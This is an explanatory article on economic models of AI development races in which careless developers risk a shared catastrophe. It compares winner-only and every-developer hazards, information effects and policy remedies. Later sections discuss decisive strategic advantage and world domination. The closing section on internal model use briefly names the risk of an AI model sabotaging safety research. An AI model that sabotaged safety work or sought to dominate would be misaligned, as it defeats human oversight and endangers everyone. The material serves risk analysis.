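# Technology races in which only the winner's system can cause catastrophe, and races in which every developer's work can

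## Where catastrophe risk can arise in a technology race

In a technology race, several developers, usually companies or states, compete to finish a new technology first because the winner gets a reward that the others do not. Economists have built mathematical models of such races since the late 1970s. In the early models, a developer could waste its money and lose, but its research put nobody else in danger (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). In a newer group of models, the technology, or the work of developing it, may cause a catastrophe that ruins the winner and the losers alike. Most of these newer models are about artificial intelligence, though some have also been applied to nuclear and biological weapons.

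The newer models share most of their parts but differ on whose activity can cause the catastrophe. This difference changes their conclusions about long races, quitting and developers who are behind.

### The common frame

In a technology race, several developers compete for a prize, and each chooses how to balance speed against safety. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and whatever else the developers had at stake. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a compact model of this. Each team has a capability and picks a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Its score in the race is its capability minus its precautions, so more precautions slow it down.

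Other authors model the choice between speed and safety differently, so "unsafe" can mean cutting corners in one model and merely refusing to slow down in another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between the two. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level.) Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds each firm's safety effort fixed and lets it choose only how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a steady pace that neither firm controls, and being careful means waiting for that research.

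Nearly all of these papers predict what the developers will do by finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest how real teams might reach one. Each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others' reductions, until reducing them further would no longer benefit it.

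An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that the case for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is defection, and disputes that the real race is one.

How much a developer will risk to win depends partly on how bad it considers a rival's success, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. They value a team's own safe success at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not care who builds the technology as long as it is safe, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose that any team's system would be safe with probability 0.8. A team with enmity 0.1 then gains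 only 0.08 on average by winning instead of losing, while a team with enmity 0.9 gains 0.72. The second team therefore has nine times as much reason to reduce its precautions for a slightly better chance of winning.

Enmity can be high between firms that don't hate each other but want the same market. In Gan's model, every company that survives has a business of some value, and the winner also gets a prize, which Gan sets at three times that value in the main numerical example. A loser therefore ends up with a quarter of what the winner has, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75, leaving aside the cost of arriving late.

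### Two ways of deciding who wins

Armstrong and colleagues use the simplest rule, under which the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Competition is therefore intense when two teams are close, because a tiny cut in precautions can turn a certain loss into a certain win.

The alternative is a contest function, a formula that turns a lead into better odds. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use one for two states with scores k₁ and k₂. State 1 wins with probability

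exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where exp(x) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power x, and m is the decisiveness of the race. Take a lead of 0.2. If m is 0, the lead is worthless and each state wins half the time. If m is 5, the leader wins about 73 percent of the time, and at m = 50 it wins almost always. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the rule that the highest score wins.

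Gan uses the same kind of function with arrival dates instead of scores. In the main example, a company one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were tied.

Decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how sure the participants seemed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists in several countries were still publishing fission results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and American spending to speed it up rose steeply. This is consistent with rising decisiveness, although the war alone would also explain much of the haste.

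### Measuring danger that builds up over time

If only one finished system can cause a catastrophe, a single probability describes the risk. In the Armstrong model, the probability that the winner's system fails is 1 minus its level of precautions, regardless of how long the team took to build it. If a catastrophe can occur at any time during months or years of work, the risk is measured by a hazard rate, which is the rate per unit of time at which the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet.

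In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so here it is about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because the risk in later months only matters if the earlier months passed safely.

The cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal when both are low, but they diverge as the hazard rises. In Gan's main example, three racing companies face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Doubling that hazard raises the probability to only about 94 percent. Modellers prefer to work with hazards because they can add hazards from different months or sources.

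### Whose activity is dangerous?

Four answers appear in this literature, and an author's choice among them often takes up no more than a line or a footnote.

Armstrong and colleagues assume winner-only risk, meaning that only the system of the developer who finishes first can cause a catastrophe. Similarly, if three caterers compete to cook for a street party, only the one that gets the job can poison the guests, who include the two losing caterers. Dirt in the losers' kitchens harms nobody. Before the first atomic test in 1945, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. That risk was also winner-only, because an unfinished German bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, however carelessly the Germans worked.

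Under an every-developer hazard, each active developer adds its own chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that hits everyone. It is like a wooden apartment building where every tenant keeps a stove burning, and a fire in any flat burns down all of them. In Gan's model of AI companies, a catastrophe that begins at any one company wipes out the stakes of all. Biological research has had accidents of this type. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the deadly anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which came from a weapons laboratory, and the influenza epidemic of 1977–1978, whose virus seems likely to have escaped from a research laboratory. Neither accident depended on anyone winning a race. They are evidence about where a disaster can start, but because both fell far short of ruining everybody, they don't indicate how large one can get.

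A frontier hazard depends only on the capability of the most advanced developer. It resembles the risk to two crews digging in the same street, above a gas main that lies at the same unknown depth under both. An explosion would kill both crews, but only the deeper hole can cause one, because the other crew is digging at depths already known to be clear. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes AI development in nearly the same way, with disaster striking when the leading firm crosses an unknown threshold, regardless of how close behind its rival is.

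The last possible source of risk is systems deployed after the first. Even if the winner does everything right, each runner-up, meaning a developer that deploys its own system later, brings a new chance of disaster. Similarly, the first boat launched on a lake each season may be clean, but the next can still carry in an invasive mussel that spoils the lake for every owner. This possibility arises in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe, since a state that trails in the race faces that decision too.

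A paper can use both assumptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues first assume that only the winner's system can cause catastrophe, and later let the losing state's tests also affect overall safety, with a weight of up to one half.

### Shared catastrophe and private setback

All four answers assume that a catastrophe harms every team. In the Armstrong model, every team gets a payoff of 0 after a disaster, whichever team caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes this assumption explicit when it restates the model.

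Some models of AI races include no shared catastrophe, although the papers presenting them use the words "disaster" and "unsafe". In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers can skip safety procedures to move faster, but a developer that does so risks a setback in which it loses its own earnings and its rivals are unharmed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar game played by pairs of people. Players chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half, and each unsafe move raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The experiment can show how people respond to competitive pressure, but it is only indirect evidence of how they would act if their carelessness also destroyed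 their opponent.

Whether a failure would harm only the firm responsible or every firm affects what a developer gains by waiting. If it would harm only the firm responsible, a cautious firm can let its rival go first and be unhurt if the rival's technology fails. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, observes that a shared catastrophe removes this protection because it also ruins the firm that waited. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part in the race, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

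Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a developer deploys or waits, since it lowers the value of both by the same amount. This holds only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whether or not that developer holds back. In Gan's model, however, a company that slows down can reduce the total hazard by reducing its own part of it, so the shared danger still restrains it, though less than it would restrain a single owner of the whole industry. Han and colleagues report that their main results still hold when the setback is shared. The effect of shared damage on incentives varies between models, so each model has to be checked for how much a developer's own restraint lowers the risk it faces.

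### Where the four answers disagree

Three practical questions get different answers depending on the source of the danger.

The source of the risk affects what laggards do and how much it matters. A laggard is any developer behind the leader, which is the developer closest to finishing. It may give up, keep working carefully, or take more risks to go faster. Under winner-only risk, a laggard's risk-taking can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, although the threat of its winning may push the leader to take less care. Under an every-developer hazard, a laggard's daily work is dangerous even if it has no hope of catching up. Under a frontier hazard, where only the leader's work is dangerous, a laggard adds no danger until it overtakes. Where runners-up can cause the catastrophe, the danger from a laggard depends on whether it deploys its system after losing the race.

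Where the risk arises also affects whether a longer race is more dangerous. Extra months add risk by themselves if every month of work carries a risk, but not if only the finished product is dangerous. But slower work can also be safer. Gan separates state hazard, which accrues for each month that a system of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which accrues for each unit of capability gained. Delay adds months of state hazard and gives safety research more time to reduce both kinds, and either effect can be larger.

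A developer that quits the race may remove a source of danger, relieve the pressure on the others, or change only who wins. The effect of every developer stopping also depends on the model. In *Racing to Ruin*, advancing the technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when the firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, systems that are already too advanced for the available safety knowledge stay dangerous during a pause until that knowledge catches up.

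## Models in which only the winner's system is dangerous

If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, a race has a single dangerous moment, when the winner starts using what it has built. This makes the mathematics simple enough to work through by hand. Armstrong and colleagues published a model of this kind as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016, and several later models start from it. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues state the winner-only assumption and add that a team that rushes out a disastrous system before the others counts as the winner.

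### The rules of the Armstrong model

Each of n teams has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its system is safe with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity, and 0 if there is a disaster.

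The value of μ determines how much a team can gain from carelessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, while two teams' capabilities can differ by up to μ. The most capable team usually wins if μ is 10, however careless the others are, but carelessness matters far more than capability if μ is 0.1. As μ approaches 0, precautions in equilibrium also approach 0.

This model assumes that full precautions remove all risk, so a team without rivals would be perfectly safe, and all the danger comes from competition. The assumption is generous, since there may be nobody who knows how to make the technology safe. If full precautions left some risk, no change in the race could remove all the danger.

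Each team also chooses its precautions only once and cannot watch its rivals and respond. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that problems of monitoring rivals, or of coordinating with them over time, therefore do not arise.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability (no information), teams that know only their own (private information) and teams that know everybody's (public information). The example used here for all three cases has two teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, so a team gets nothing unless it wins safely.

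### No information

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were nearly in the position of not knowing their own team's capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

Since all the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same s in the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues study, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose that one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to a rival that is just as careful, is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. The gain is therefore ε × es/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

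s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1. Precautions fall as enmity or the number of teams rises.

In the example, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0. If a team cut its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005, but the extra risk in the half of races it would have won anyway would exactly cancel that gain. The example is therefore on the boundary of perfect safety. If μ were 1.8 instead of 2, precautions would be 0.9 and the risk would be 10 percent.

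### Private information

A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its precautions to it. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Reducing its precautions slightly lets it beat rivals that are slightly more capable than itself. How many more it beats depends on how steeply scores rise with capability, which is 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the rate at which precautions rise with capability. Setting the gain equal to the cost, as before, and cancelling the common terms gives

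e(n − 1) × s(x) = x × (1 − s′(x)).

If precautions are a fixed multiple of capability, this equation has the solution

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's precautions are half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. The weak team takes fewer precautions because it wins only 20 percent of the time, and its precautions make no difference when it loses. The strong team wins 80 percent of the time, so if it took fewer precautions, it would usually be adding risk to a race it would have won anyway.

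The more capable team still wins, because the score, x/2, rises with capability. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's precautions average 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 percent. Half of that risk comes from the quarter of races in which both teams have a capability below 1. In those races the chance of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 22 percent in the rest.

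### Public information

When everyone knows everyone's capability, precautions depend on the gap between the two best teams. Suppose that the leader takes precautions s. The second team can match the leader's score only by choosing precautions of s − gap. Winning like that would give it a payoff of s − gap, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than gap/e. The leader therefore chooses

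s = gap/e,

the highest level at which the second team has no reason to challenge it, with the usual ceiling of 1.

With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's precautions are 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent. If the teams adjusted their precautions in turn, starting with the leader at full precautions, the second team could win by lowering its own to just under 0.7. The leader would then cut its precautions a little to regain first place, and the second team would undercut it again, until the second team had no precautions left to give up. The leader could then win with precautions of 0.3.

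The overall risk is an average over all possible gaps. When two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 2, a gap of size g has a probability density of 1 − g/2, so small gaps are more common than large ones. A gap below 1 gives a risk of 1 − g, and a larger gap gives no risk. Multiplying the risk by the density and adding up over all gaps from 0 to 1 gives 5/12, or about 42 percent. A quarter of races carry no risk because the leader is at least 1 ahead. In the rest, the risk averages 56 percent.

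### Why knowing more raises the risk

In this example, the risk is 0 when the teams know nothing, 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent when each knows every team's. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing something true.

A team that doesn't know its position can't limit its cuts in precautions to the races where they would help it win. Any cut also applies to races it would have won easily and races it could never win, and in most of them the cut would not change the winner. With private information, weak teams learn that they have little to lose by being careless, and when information is public, two closely matched teams can see that a small cut will decide the race.

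The effect also depends on μ. Applying the formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1 gives these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The risk in every column falls as capability becomes more important, but it falls much faster under private information than under public information. Under private information, a reckless winner must be a weak team, so every other team must be even weaker. With two teams, doubling μ cuts the chance of a reckless winner to about a quarter. Under public information, a race is dangerous whenever the best two teams are close in capability, even if both are excellent, and doubling μ only roughly halves the chance of that.

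Private information can be more dangerous than public information, though. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 50 percent with no information, 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. No team can have much capability when μ is so low, so under private information even the most capable team takes few precautions. Under public information, a team that sees it is clearly ahead can be more careful. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information until μ reaches about 1.7.

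This makes it hard to turn the result into advice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share what they know about their capabilities when enmity and μ are low, and keep it secret when either is high, but they warn that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements. Reducing enmity is a safer recommendation because it never raises the risk in the model. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 in the main example reduces the risk from 33 to 19 percent with private information and from 42 to 23 percent with public information. They suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreed aims. They have less hope of changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour lines of research in which cutting corners gains little.

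### What laggards do in this model

The most capable team wins in all three cases, just as it would if every team took full precautions. Giving up precautions therefore makes the winner's system more dangerous without changing who wins.

With public information, the second team never wins, but how close it is to the leader determines the leader's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model includes the Armstrong model as a limiting case, show that the second team's precautions are 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader with precautions of 0.5 would face a second team with precautions of only 0.05. The second team's low precautions harm nobody directly, because its system never comes into use, but the leader would lose to it if the leader were more careful.

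Teams below second place have no effect once every team's capability is known. The third team would have to give up even more safety than the second to catch the leader, so if the second team can't overtake the leader, the third can't either. If the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, for example, the outcome is the same whether two teams are behind it or twenty.

That holds only for a given set of capabilities. Before anyone knows how capable the teams will be, adding teams raises the chance that the best two will be close in capability. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the main example rise from 0, 33 and 42 percent to 60, 67 and 67 percent.

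Under private information, a weak team takes few precautions but wins only if all the others are weaker, which is less likely when there are more teams. Adding teams can therefore lower the risk, even though it strengthens competition. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. With a μ of 2, the same change raises it from 19 to 44 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think that merging teams is usually the better policy and that splitting them up helps only in very specific situations.

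### When the better performer can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the contest function described above instead of the rule that the slightest lead wins. They keep the payoffs and the random capabilities, and their base model also keeps the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. They consider only two states, which are racing for a military technology.

The change makes laggards more directly dangerous, because a weak state that has cut its precautions may now win by luck and use its unsafe system. The change also makes cutting precautions less attractive to both states, because doing so no longer guarantees a win.

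The second of these effects usually matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that with no information or private information, the risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided by pure luck. In their simulations of the public-information case, the risk rises steeply at first, then falls slightly once decisiveness is above about 20.

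The no-information case has a fairly simple formula. Each state's precautions are

s = μ/(2eq),

with a ceiling of 1, where q is the probability that a state's capability still falls between 0 and μ after luck has raised or lowered it. Without luck, q is 1 and the formula is the Armstrong one for two teams. The more luck there is, the smaller q becomes, and the more careful the states are. With a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, which are the values in the authors' main simulation, the formula gives a risk of about 1 percent at a decisiveness of 5 and 11 percent at 10. The risk approaches 20 percent as decisiveness grows without limit.

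Luck also changes which kind of information is most dangerous. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability (private information). But in the main simulation, private information is riskier than public information until decisiveness reaches about 6, where a developer with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. Above that level, public information is riskier.

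This is because states respond to luck at different speeds in the two cases. Under public information, the most dangerous races are between states that are almost tied. In those races, a little luck greatly reduces what a state can gain from a small cut in precautions, so both states quickly become more careful. Under private information, the gap between the states is typically larger and a little luck hardly changes the odds, so they restore their precautions much more slowly.

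The crossing point comes from one pair of values, so its position should not be taken as a general rule. For the same pair, the Armstrong formulas give a risk of about 49 percent under both private and public information, so the disadvantage of public information disappears again if the race becomes perfectly decisive. The finding that seems robust is that learning about a rival can make a race safer if the rival turns out to be far away, and more dangerous if the rival is close.

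Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds of them as early as 1959, a belief that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged. The United States rushed to build missiles because secrecy led it to think, wrongly, that it was behind. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviets only 4. In the satellite race, by contrast, the United States sped up after learning that it really was behind. It had underestimated the Soviet programme and given its own little priority. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower made the delayed American project a priority again. An American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

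These cases support the claim that a state's beliefs about its rival affect how much it hurries. They are weak evidence about catastrophe risk, because a failed satellite launch did not endanger the other side, and the missile race was as much about the number of missiles as about being first.

Between states, too, enmity depends on both hostility and the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if the rival project had been British instead of German, since Britain was an ally. But even bitter rivals would probably not take many risks to finish a slightly better tank first, because losing that race would do them little harm.

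Competitors may also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. In an extension of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies care more than autocracies. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's weaker precautions by reducing its own.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

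In the Armstrong model, precautions lower a team's score, but the model leaves out when the technology arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include it. In their model, spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first and makes AGI arrive sooner. Spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe, which they call doom risk, but delays AGI.

They find that splitting an industry into more firms makes it faster and more dangerous, even if its total resources stay the same. Each firm in a more crowded race spends a larger share of its money and computing power on speed, which leaves less for safety.

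The number of firms also determines whether a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which competition makes AGI so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value, yet firms race anyway.

A made-up example illustrates Dziuda's point that staying out of the race does not protect a firm. Suppose AGI would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.6, whoever builds it. A firm values a safe victory at 10, a catastrophe at −8, and either a rival's safe victory or a world without AGI at 0. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8 on average, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival would otherwise build it, losing is worth −0.6 × 8 = −4.8 on average, so the firm is better off trying to win.

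The Armstrong model can't produce this result. In that model some team always finishes and disaster has the lowest possible payoff, so teams never compare the race with a future in which nobody builds the technology. A model that includes this comparison can show that a race is bad even for the teams that choose to enter it.

Giving every firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but the effect on doom risk reverses at the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both safety and speed. In a crowded industry, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms, even though they would slow development. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then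 supporting those that remain.

Another possible remedy is for one firm to commit convincingly to slower, safer development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private firms. The same reasoning may explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since common rules would reduce the pressure on each to keep up.

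In the Armstrong model, both teams can benefit if the leader commits to full precautions. With public information, an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 between two teams, the leader's equilibrium precautions are 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2, and the laggard's is 0.1. If the leader could bind itself to full precautions before the laggard chose, the laggard would win with precautions just under 0.9, for a payoff of about 0.9. The former leader would get about 0.45, more than twice what it got by winning. The commitment has to come first and be believable, because if the leader became careful while the laggard was still careless, it would lose to an unsafe system. The leader also has to care enough about safety to accept a rival's victory, which a team with an enmity of 1 would not.

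*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is probably an example of winner-only risk, but neither its abstract nor the Harris School's account confirms that doom risk in the model depends on the winner's safety spending alone. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as the Armstrong race with market structure added, which suggests that only the winner's spending matters. However, the results above would also fit a model in which the losing firms' neglect of safety added to the danger.

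## Why modellers assume that only the winner matters

Armstrong and colleagues state the winner-only assumption but don't argue for it. An argument for it would need three claims:

1. Nothing that developers do before one of them finishes can cause a catastrophe.
2. The first finished system settles the outcome.
3. Whatever later developers do is harmless, or the winner prevents it.

If unfinished systems can cause a catastrophe, a developer that never wins may still cause one. If the first finished system doesn't settle the race, another developer's system may. Even after the race is settled, the losers may still finish their own systems and run them.

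### A simpler model

The assumption also keeps the mathematics simple, so modellers have a reason to use it even if it is false. A team in the Armstrong model needs to consider only its chance of winning and the precautions of whichever team wins. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out, including levels of enmity that vary between teams, uncertain estimates of capability and a race that unfolds over time. They judge that the simple model still gives useful insights.

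Assuming that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe makes a race easier to model. In the earlier race, the leader's precautions are 0.5 and the second team's are 0.05, and the risk is 50 percent because only the leader's system matters. If the second team's system could also cause a catastrophe, the same precautions would keep both systems safe only 2.5 percent of the time. But the teams would choose different precautions, because the second team's carelessness would endanger the second team itself even when it lost. A modeller would have to find a new equilibrium, which with twenty laggards would involve the precautions of all twenty-one teams.

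### A disaster that counts as a win

In the footnote mentioned earlier, Armstrong and colleagues count a careless team that "gets a disastrous AI first" as the winner.

On a narrow reading, "win" has its ordinary meaning of finishing first. This then just applies the model's rules, under which a reckless team may finish first and its finished system may then fail.

On a broad reading, any team that causes a disaster counts as the winner, even if its system is unfinished. The assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe is then true by definition, but the model's formulas stop working. In the private-information example, the stronger team has precautions of 0.8 and the weaker team 0.2. The stronger team wins, so the model gives a risk of 20 percent. If the weaker team's unfinished system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before the stronger team finishes, the total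 risk is 28 percent (10 percent plus 20 percent of the remaining 90). The weaker team also "wins" a tenth of the time, despite its lower score.

A modeller could fix this by giving each team its own chance of causing a disaster while it works, but the result would be a model of every-developer hazard, which matches a winner-only model only in special cases. The footnote therefore covers the danger of a rushed finish but not of an accident along the way. The narrow reading also fits the wording better, because Armstrong and colleagues describe a team that already has its AI.

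### Would the first system settle the outcome?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI would be very powerful and transformative. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, developed this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, 2016).

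A project with such an advantage would have the power to dominate the world but could choose not to use it, in which case later developers could carry on. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, distinguishes the advantage from a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to form a singleton.

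The argument that the leader will gain a decisive advantage depends on how long its lead is and how fast capability grows. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead. Suppose that a leader is six months ahead and its rival follows the same path. The leader is about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. *The polarity problem* similarly treats one dominant system as likely if the first system gains power quickly relative to the delay before the next one appears.

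The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues the opposite in a guest contribution to Grace's post. New technologies usually spread across the world, or at least across a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

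A reader objected that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the main armies or steal what others produced. Christiano replied that the project would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that a dominant firm would more likely have its own assets confiscated. The estimate also depends on the project's size. By the same arithmetic, a project with a $100 billion budget would need only a 100-fold rise.

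AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that gradual progress, as well as a sudden jump, could produce a decisive advantage. A follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, describes a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, so a six-month lead would contain as much progress as 5 to 50 years of the Industrial Revolution. In the follow-up, however, the original author calls one of the first post's key arguments importantly flawed and offers an improved version. The comparison also assumes that the lead stays six months long as everything else speeds up, but it will shrink if rivals learn to copy faster too.

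Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Luisa Rodriguez, in notes on a podcast interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, reports the guests' view that an attacker can hardly be confident a first strike would work, because it cannot test one on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal of 400 warheads would leave 20 for retaliation. The guests think a cyberattack on the networks between leaders and their weapons is more plausible than an attack on deep bunkers, but near-certainty of success would still be very hard to achieve. If they are right, a state could win the race to advanced AI and still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear rival.

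### What recent AI progress adds

The speed of progress has become easier to measure. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

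At double speed, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to, so the speedup strengthens the case for a decisive advantage. But a doubling is far smaller than the hundredfold or greater gains in Christiano's argument. METR also studied only one company. If its rivals are speeding up just as much, they will catch up to any given point in half the time, and the leader will be no further ahead than before.

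Whether rivals catch up also depends on how easily knowledge spreads. *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. This suggested that leads erode, though the article points out that companies with equally capable models can still have very different economic results. Leading companies are also trying to stop their knowledge from spreading. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Companies may also hold back models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors.

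The belief that the first system will be decisive can make the period before it dangerous, because a state that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has a reason to attack first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" and possible preemptive strikes makes the race less stable. So the more decisive the winner's system would be, the harder it is to assume that nothing catastrophic can happen before it exists. When Root adds existential and other risks that accumulate over time, conditions for cooperation can appear.

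### Is work before the finish safe?

AI companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, usually for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic was using an early version of its Mythos Preview model by February 24, 2026, but did not announce it until April 7, and then released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

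An AI model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. It may have access to the code and computers used to train and test other models, and staff may run versions without the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues worry about sabotage of safety research, misuse by employees and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Theft is especially hard to fit into a winner-only race model, because the thief gets a powerful system without having finished one and can then remove its safeguards. But Delaney and colleagues also think that outsiders would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one.

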